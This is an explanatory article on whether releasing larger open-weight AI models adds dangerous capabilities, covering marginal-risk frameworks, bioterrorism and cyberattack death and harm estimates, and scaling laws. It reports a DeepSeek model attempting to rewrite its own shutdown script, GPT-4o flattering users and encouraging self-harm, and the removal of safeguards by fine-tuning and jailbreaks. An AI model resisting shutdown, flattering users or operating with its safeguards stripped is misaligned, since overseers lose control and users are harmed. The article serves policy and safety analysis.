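# Do larger open-weight AI models create dangerous capabilities? The claims and the evidence

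## What is claimed about open-weight models, and the terms needed to test it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Researchers, companies and officials have disagreed since 2019 about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Some fear that criminals or hostile governments will use freely available models to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Others think the added danger is small or unproven, or that the benefits of openness outweigh it.

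### What a download contains

A language model is a long calculation that converts text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The fixed numbers are called weights. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, describes them as learned parameters laid over a model's architecture. They are learned in the sense that training starts with random numbers and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the predictions improve. Nearly everything the finished model can do depends on the weights, so anyone who has them and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

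The files are large, but desktop computers can now run them. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models fit on one personal device. The owner of a copy can run it offline, study its inner workings, merge it with another model, or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because most of the skill is already in the weights.

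"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, as InfoQ (2024) reported, a developer must also supply the training code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not necessarily all the data. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, classes OLMo and Pythia as open-source and Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight only. He treats the difference as a spectrum. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

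Licences vary too. DeepSeek's licence permits almost any use, while Moonshot and Meta require some large businesses to sign a separate agreement. Courts have yet to test many of these terms. None of this matters much for misuse, because a criminal needs the weights but not the training data, and a clause forbidding hacking does not stop a downloaded copy from running.

### Which safeguards disappear on release

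Developers guard against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by adding safeguards around them. They filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the safeguards outside the model are the first to be lost. A filter is a separate program, so users can leave it out even if the developer publishes it with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable. Identity checks and account bans don't apply when the model runs on a private machine. Nobody keeps central logs of those machines either, so researchers struggle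 to find out how people use open-weight models, whether the use is helpful or harmful.

Downloading a model's weights also brings its trained refusals, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given the year DeepSeek became famous, Casper invited his audience to search Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search returned about 7,000 models that people had altered specifically to remove their safeguards. Casper and his co-authors think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can realistically hope only to make this laborious.

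Many people who use open-weight models are still subject to the outer layer, because they rent access from a hosting company that can filter requests just as a closed developer does. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives a rough sense of how much filtering helps in one case. In tests by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without those guardrails.

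Open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) opposes a ban on such models but agrees that they have no "kill switch".

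### From GPT-2 to the Chinese models of 2026

The argument began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full weights because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Muse Spark Open has more than five hundred times as many. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 first, larger ones over the following months, and the complete model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

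Meta made open weights prominent again in 2023. It offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February, and someone leaked the weights to the public within about two weeks. In July, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 openly, under a licence that let most businesses use the model. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral in December.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It was close to the best closed models of the day. Lambert's timeline of key releases shows a shift towards Chinese models. Of the eight models it lists for 2023 and 2024, four are from Meta, two from Mistral and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten from R1 to August 2026, nine are Chinese. The exception is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 as its first open-weight language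 model since GPT-2.

Observers have expected Beijing to stop open-weight releases ever since R1, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), but the releases have continued. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. By then CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its skill at hacking, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This revived staged release, which had been used seven years earlier for GPT-2, a far less worrying model.

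American companies have tried to catch up. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, and Thinking Machines, a San Francisco start-up, followed with Inkling 2 Small. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, but still far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese developers have become more guarded. On 3 December DeepSeek announced that it would keep publishing weights, but that approving a model for its online service would no longer mean approving it for download.

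### Three claims in one

People who say that bigger open models are dangerous usually make three claims. Any one can be true while another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The scaling claim is that scaling produces dangerous capabilities. Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, its training data or the computation spent on it, whether in training or in use. A dangerous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, whether or not the model is willing to use it. "Larger" is an imprecise word for scaling, as GLM-5.3 shows. In *GLM-5.3*, the description published with the weights, Z.ai said it had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. Scores on tests of exploiting software flaws still more than doubled. Z.ai called the new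 hacking skill "emergent" and said it had grown faster than expected, but Axios reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities. The final score alone is not enough to determine how much of the skill came from more computation and how much came from the choice of what to practise.

The access claim is that releasing a model's weights makes these capabilities available without safeguards. The claim would be false for a model whose developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It would matter much less if the safeguards on closed models were so weak that an attacker could do just as much with a closed model.

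The harm claim is that releasing a model adds substantial expected harm beyond what would have happened anyway. This added harm is called marginal risk. The harm claim can be false even when the other two claims are true, because attackers may already have equally good tools, may lack something else they need, or may face defenders who gain more from the same model than they do.

The claim that a model has a dangerous capability is easily confused with the claim that releasing it has made people less safe. Staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This is good evidence that the capability exists and that a downloaded model will supply it. To conclude that the release of GLM-5.3 has made Firefox users less safe, one would also have to know whether criminals would use the model this way,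 whether they would have found the flaw without it, and whether the browser's makers would have fixed it first. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that after finding the flaw, somebody must still set up the page and draw victims to it.

More than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert had seen "little public evidence that much has changed" and took this as a strong reason to doubt the predictions of harm. That inference is uncertain, because a month is a short time and it is usually unclear which model, if any, helped an attacker. By the end of October, a wave of newly disclosed vulnerabilities had made him nervous about his judgement, though he largely stood by it.

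### The case for restricting release and the case for openness

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are the most prominent advocates of caution. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Their case is best understood as an argument about giving defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers have similar models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from end to end by itself. The company gave it to trusted defenders instead of selling it to everyone, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Publishing the weights of a similar model would end that head start for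 all defenders at once.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that this has now happened. In their simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. A separate argument for caution is that release cannot be undone. A developer who delays can still publish later, so there is reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, so the paper's conclusion suits its business, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3, and much of the dispute is about how much they benefit compared with attackers.

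The supporters of openness are a more mixed group. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The letter's leading promoter was Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until the company announced his resignation in November. Nvidia had a commercial motive because, as Lambert observes, it would rather sell chips to many customers than depend on a few large ones that might design their own.

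Even some people who study the risks support the scientific argument for open weights. Outsiders can experiment on the internals of a downloaded model, which a closed developer's interface rarely allows, and Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Lambert argues more broadly that open work drives long-term progress in all areas, including safety. On the more practical matter of privacy, Hedlin notes that businesses and researchers want to adapt models to their own tasks while keeping proprietary data on systems they control.

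Z.ai takes the opposite position from Anthropic on defence. Baptista and Chen reported its view that advanced security tools should reach small teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, not only the customers of a few closed developers. The security researcher Joshua Saxe gives more detailed reasoning in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. He also argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. He admits that attackers can strip the safety training out of an open-weight model and tune it for offence. His argument therefore depends on how quickly defenders adopt the tools. It is weakest for the small organisations that Z.ai has in mind, since a hospital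 or a town council may take months to install a fix that already exists.

Another argument for open models is that they help prevent extreme concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, considers this the clearest argument for them, though she is evidently concerned about their risks too, since she co-wrote Casper's paper on the subject. Of all the benefits, this one depends most on releasing the best models. A law firm that wants to keep its files in-house may do well enough with last year's model, but if only last year's models were open, the public would still depend on a handful of companies for the most powerful ones.

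Hedlin argues that an American ban on open-weight models would reduce American influence over how safe such models are. The most capable ones are mostly Chinese, and people could still download them after a ban.

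## Theoretical arguments about marginal risk and expected harm

Hedlin's point that people could still download Chinese models after an American ban is an argument about marginal risk. Much of the theoretical dispute over open weights is about what a release should be compared with, because estimates of the same model's marginal risk can vary greatly with the comparison.

### Six steps for assessing a claim of harm

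*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed the framework that later writers often start from. About half of its 25 authors worked at universities, and some of the others worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. It covers seven kinds of misuse that researchers had linked to open models: biological weapons, cyberattacks, voice-cloning scams, spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), disinformation, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material.

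The framework adapts threat modelling, a method from computer security, and has six steps. Spear phishing shows how they work:

1. Identify the threat. Who would send the emails, with what skills and money, and how would they use a model?
2. Establish the existing risk. How much damage does phishing do without open models?
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and warnings built into operating systems.
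4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do open models let fraudsters do more than they could with older tools or a closed model, and do the resulting emails get past the defences?
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt, including by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then took one earlier study of each kind of misuse and checked which steps it covered. Of the seven studies, only the one on computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. The phishing study showed that language models could write personalised emails, but not that those emails would get past filters. The disinformation study calculated how much a propagandist would save on writing, but left out the cost of distributing the material, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably larger. The study of pandemic viruses described the threat clearly, but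 did not compare the model's help with what was already on the internet.

As Kapoor and colleagues say, these gaps do not make the studies wrong, but they do mean that the studies alone do not show that open models add risk. It would be equally wrong to conclude that the risk is low. Whether a developer should hold back a model because of an unproven danger depends on who has to prove what, and the framework has no rule for that.

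The paper also applies the six steps to two cases. It finds considerable marginal risk from open image models used to make sexual images of real people, because users could tune a model to depict a specific person, the models ran on ordinary laptops, victims had already come forward, and good defences were hard to imagine. It finds low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same.

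The second finding dates from 2024. Its example was that ChatGPT and Llama 2 could both spot a known flaw in a few lines of code, and it relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption is now in doubt because Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox. The framework is still valid because stating the assumption is part of it, but the 2024 finding cannot be assumed to hold in 2026.

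Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework does not compare risks with benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, so it is not enough to decide whether to release one. They also note that it covers only dangers someone has already identified.

### One release, three baselines

Marginal risk can be written as a subtraction:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

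Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a simple kind of attack, it is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the damage done by each success. The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm without the release is hard to estimate because nobody observes the world in which the release did not happen, so analysts have to choose a baseline to stand in for it.

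Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 200 times a year, and each success costs the victim $10 million. If 10% of attempts succeed with a new open-weight model, the expected harm is 200 × 0.10 × $10 million, or $200 million a year. The model's marginal risk depends on what the criminals would have used instead.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | Expected harm without the release | Marginal risk |
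|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | $40 million | $160 million |
| Existing open-weight models | 9% | $180 million | $20 million |
| The same model as a guarded closed service | 4% | $80 million | $120 million |

The 4% for the closed service comes from assuming that a quarter of attackers get past its safeguards and succeed 10% of the time, while the rest use web search instead and succeed 2% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the quality of the safeguards. If nine in ten attackers got past them, the chance of success would be 9.2% and the marginal risk of publishing the weights would fall from $120 million to $16 million. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

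Each row uses a different baseline. The web-search baseline measures what a capable, unguarded model adds to a world without language models. The closed-service baseline measures the effect of publishing the weights instead of selling access, when no other open model is available. A developer deciding today needs a baseline that includes all of these tools, since attackers could use any of them. If a quarter of attackers got past the closed service and the others used an existing open-weight model, 9.25% of attempts would succeed, and the new release would add $15 million in expected harm.

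Marginal risk also depends on timing. If a rival would publish an equally capable model six months later anyway, the developer's release adds only about six months of risk.

Published estimates often use a baseline without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that uses historical attack rates, case studies and expert opinion to estimate the risk without language models, then adds the models' effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, comparing no significant use of AI with full use by every attacker. These methods can estimate how much AI adds to crime, but estimating how much one more open-weight release adds would require rerunning them with existing models in the baseline.

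Stating marginal risk as a percentage can be misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A model that doubles a very rare harm may matter less than one that slightly increases a common one.

### Many small increases

The main objection to judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk is that each one can look harmless even if the series leads to a bad outcome, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that marginal increases in risk can compound into a substantial total, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against previous ones a "slippery slope".

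In the invented example, suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than $20 million in expected harm a year. Attackers using only web search succeed 2% of the time, and each of eight successive releases raises their chance of success by one percentage point. Every release adds exactly $20 million and passes the test, yet annual harm rises from $40 million to $200 million. The total increase of $160 million is also the marginal risk of the last model measured against web search. Anyone who keeps a running total can see this increase, but the rule doesn't limit it.

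The reply is that the increment still correctly measures the effect of one developer's decision. If the eighth developer withholds its model, attackers will still succeed 9% of the time using the seventh. Society avoids $20 million of harm, not $160 million, and loses whatever benefits the eighth model would have brought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged the danger of "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). But it pointed out that a fixed historical baseline could put developers who stick to it at a disadvantage when others don't, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

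I find no fault in the reply for a single decision made in isolation, but developers watch each other.

Suppose two developers are each about to publish the same new model. Each reasons that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds nothing. Both publish, and together they cause $20 million of harm that neither counts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of this pattern, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral argument that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk.

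In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, question the argument that matching a rival's dangerous model adds no risk. They compare it to the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would hold all five liable. The argument also assumes that criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

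Because nobody can recall published weights, open releases also make the accumulation harder to reverse, though the baseline can still fall if defences improve.

One solution is to use the increment to judge what each decision changes and a fixed baseline to limit the total. In the example, a limit of $100 million above the web-search level would allow five releases and stop the sixth, although the sixth adds no more than the first did. The sixth developer could reasonably complain that its competitors had used up the allowance. An authority over all the developers would have to set the limit and divide it up. Williams and colleagues think the gradual build-up is especially plausible if no body monitors the total.

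Until the choice of baseline is settled, developers could at least say which one they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) found that they did so inconsistently. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled anything that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. DeepSeek faces the same choice when it picks reference models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the question as unresolved.

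### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, after Anthropic said that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and closed models have high-quality safeguards.

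Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths is an average that comes from a small chance of a catastrophe, and most years would have no deaths. He starts from about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and supposes that the models would raise the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths. To reach 100,000 from a pandemic of that size, the increase would have to be about 0.33%. Pandemics much worse than COVID-19 could make up the difference, and he stresses that the possible death tolls are very uneven, but he does not show the calculation. Given his assumptions, the estimate is best read as somewhere in the tens of thousands to low hundreds of thousands.

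The most important input, as Greenblatt acknowledges, is the number of people who are both willing to attempt such an attack and at least slightly competent. He adds that a few well-publicised incidents could inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings. One commenter objected that terrorists have many cheaper ways to cause mass damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that this reduces the risk substantially, but doubted that anyone could be confident that there would be almost no competent attempts, and his estimate requires only a few. The estimate also assumes that closed models are well guarded, because otherwise more of the deaths would occur without any open release.

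Greenblatt concludes that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, despite these deaths. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the economic benefits of openness are that large. But he gives a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will one day take control from humanity, and he thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

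Much depends on this judgement. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, which is about 1.6 billion deaths in expectation. Reducing that risk by one part in 16,000 would offset the 100,000 deaths expected from release, and increasing it by the same amount would double them. No one can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase the larger risk by speeding up general AI progress, and he does not fully justify his view that the balance is favourable.

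One critic commented that they had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's large models rather than much smaller ones, which could be published at less risk. Another worried that North Korea, which probably could not build a frontier model from scratch, might adapt a published one.

Greenblatt's practical advice is more cautious than his conclusion. He calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and declines to campaign for it, but he also thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up AI research considerably or survive and copy themselves without human help. His case for openness would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models. He wants developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk by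 a factor of two or three. He also wants them to push for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Righetti's method for turning tests into expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out a similar calculation in much more detail. His GovAI report considers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, releases an engineered virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is the product of six factors:

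- how many people have the relevant education and enough money;
- what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- what share of those could also carry out the plan without being stopped;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic;
- how many people an epidemic would kill.

With this structure, a test result can change a specific estimate. Suppose a controlled trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti would raise the estimated share of that group able to do the laboratory work from about 1% to 11%. This would greatly affect the total because the group has about 20 million members, compared with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. If AI could also help with planning an attack, the number of people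 able to carry one out would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000.

Righetti estimates that, without further precautions, the annual chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He simulated a range of values for each factor, so multiplying his central values does not give exactly these figures. His 90% interval for the higher death figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, and their median increase was from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000.

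The method is most useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Trials can measure how many novices succeed in a laboratory, but no test of a model can measure how many people want to start an epidemic. To estimate how many would try, Righetti compared past attempts to obtain biological weapons, attempts to assassinate American presidents, and a survey of experts and forecasters. Some of the answers differed by factors of thousands. He settled on about three in 100 million science graduates trying each year, and doubled that for the scenario with AI. Part of the estimated increase in deaths therefore comes from an assumption about motive rather than measured ability. If the true number of attempts were ten times higher in both scenarios, expected deaths would also be about ten times higher.

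Righetti and Greenblatt are closer in their overall pessimism than their totals suggest. Righetti's scenario adds about 0.85 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, several times Greenblatt's increase. But his central estimate for deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, while Greenblatt starts from COVID-19's 30 million. The scenarios are not identical, and Righetti's covers only lone attackers. Still, both consider the risk serious, even though Righetti's estimate is higher for likelihood and lower for severity.

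Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths is also for AI without safeguards in general, not for open weights specifically. Estimating the effect of an open-weight release would require subtracting the deaths that would occur anyway with closed models that have safeguards and any open-weight models already available. The release could account for all 12,000 if the closed models' safeguards stopped every attacker and no comparable open model existed, but it would account for almost none if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

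### How defensive uses enter the sum

The subtraction should also include the defensive uses that Saxe and Z.ai emphasise, because they lower the expected harm with the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai, lists these uses among the benefits of open weights. Benefits unrelated to preventing harm, such as cheaper products, should be counted separately. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, took this approach and assessed marginal benefits alongside marginal risks.

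In the invented cyberattack example, 9% of attempts succeed at baseline, when attackers have only existing open-weight models. The new model would raise this to 10%, adding $20 million of harm a year. But if defenders use it to repair enough flaws to cut that rate by a fifth, to 8%, the release would instead prevent $20 million of harm a year.

However, supporters and opponents of openness must both exclude the repairs and attacks that would have happened without the release. Suppose defenders could have made the same repairs with a guarded closed model. Without the release, attackers using the older models would succeed 7.2% of the time and cause $144 million of harm. With it, attackers would succeed 8% of the time and cause $160 million, so the release adds $16 million of harm.

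Defence can offset some types of harm more than others. In cybersecurity, the owner of a system can search it for flaws with full access to the code, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. No comparable fix exists for a sexual image that has already spread. Greenblatt's preferred defence against biological attacks is DNA screening, which depends mostly on suppliers and governments, and publishing a model does not make them act.

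The timing of a release can change the amount of harm even when the model eventually helps defenders more than attackers. Suppose the new model raises the success rate to 14% for three months, until defenders have repaired the flaws it finds, and the rate then drops to 7%. Over the year the attacks cause $175 million of harm, compared with $180 million expected without the release. But $70 million of that harm occurs in the first three months, compared with $45 million without the release. If defenders received the model three months before everyone else and finished their repairs by then, the year's harm would be $150 million. That gain disappears if they are slow to install the repairs, or if somebody leaks the weights before they have finished.

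## Evidence on whether scaling produces dangerous capabilities

The calculations of marginal risk assume that each new model makes attackers more successful. The scaling claim is that developers will keep producing such models as long as they keep adding parameters, data and computation. There is strong evidence that more computation improves a model's overall performance. It is much harder to predict how much computation a model needs to gain a particular dangerous skill, such as building a working cyberattack.

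### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model reads text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the pretraining loss is the average over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This model's perplexity would be 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

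A scaling law is a curve that relates loss to the resources used in training. For training compute, a common form is:

**L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)**

Here C is the number of operations, E is a floor on the loss because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Loss falls slowly but reliably as compute grows, so a developer can use small runs to predict the loss of a large one.

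Parameter count alone is a poor measure of how much training a model has had, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about as much compute to train as one with 10 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens. Developers often prefer the smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

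A model's loss doesn't predict whether it will have a particular dangerous skill. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text is about attacking software. If one token in 10,000 came from such material, a fall in loss on those tokens from 2 to 1 would lower the average by only 0.0001. Predicting text about an attack also differs from carrying one out, which may take many correct steps in a row. If an attack has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts. The success rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore quickly take a model from almost always failing at the whole attack to usually succeeding.

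### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 researchers at Google popularised the term "emergent abilities" for skills that appear only in larger models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near chance across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply beyond a certain size. People concerned about misuse worried that a dangerous skill might appear just as suddenly, with no sign of it in smaller models.

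*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) summarises two objections that followed. First, later small models had many of the abilities thought to require large models, often because their developers had trained them on more or better text. Second, other researchers argued that all-or-nothing scoring had produced the jumps. A sum with one wrong digit scores zero, just like a sum with every digit wrong, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the curves became smooth.

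Du and colleagues, some of whom worked at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), proposed plotting performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They found that models with the same basic design and training text performed about equally well at the same loss, whatever their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

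The disagreement has narrowed. Loss falls smoothly, and average scores across dozens of tests also follow fairly regular trends. A score on one task can still rise abruptly, and researchers still have trouble predicting when it will. The objection about scoring offers limited reassurance about security, because an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) usually either works or doesn't, so all-or-nothing scoring is close to what matters to an attacker.

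Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted models' general ratings from their release dates, then used those ratings to predict scores on individual tests, including Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Apollo published separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because better tools and prompts raise a model's score without changing its weights.

Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3's hacking skill as "emergent" has little bearing on the original dispute, because the skill came from post-training, not from a larger base model or lower pretraining loss.

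### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Regulators have used training compute to decide which models need attention, partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The proxy works best for models built in the same way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then modelled capability as:

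**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The constant k measures how much capability improves with more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b measures the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama, each of which came in several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

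Better methods account for slightly more than half of the annual rise in frontier capability, which was about 0.55 units. On the same equation, the rest corresponds to about 4.5 times more compute each year. Scaling was thus a major cause of progress, but a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the gains from better methods.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it halves every 4.6 months. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A threshold of 10^26 would miss both later models. How fast the required compute falls depends heavily on the estimate used, as the table shows.

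| Annual gain in efficiency | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute equivalent to 10^26 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 13 months | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 20 times | 9 months | 2.5 × 10^23 |

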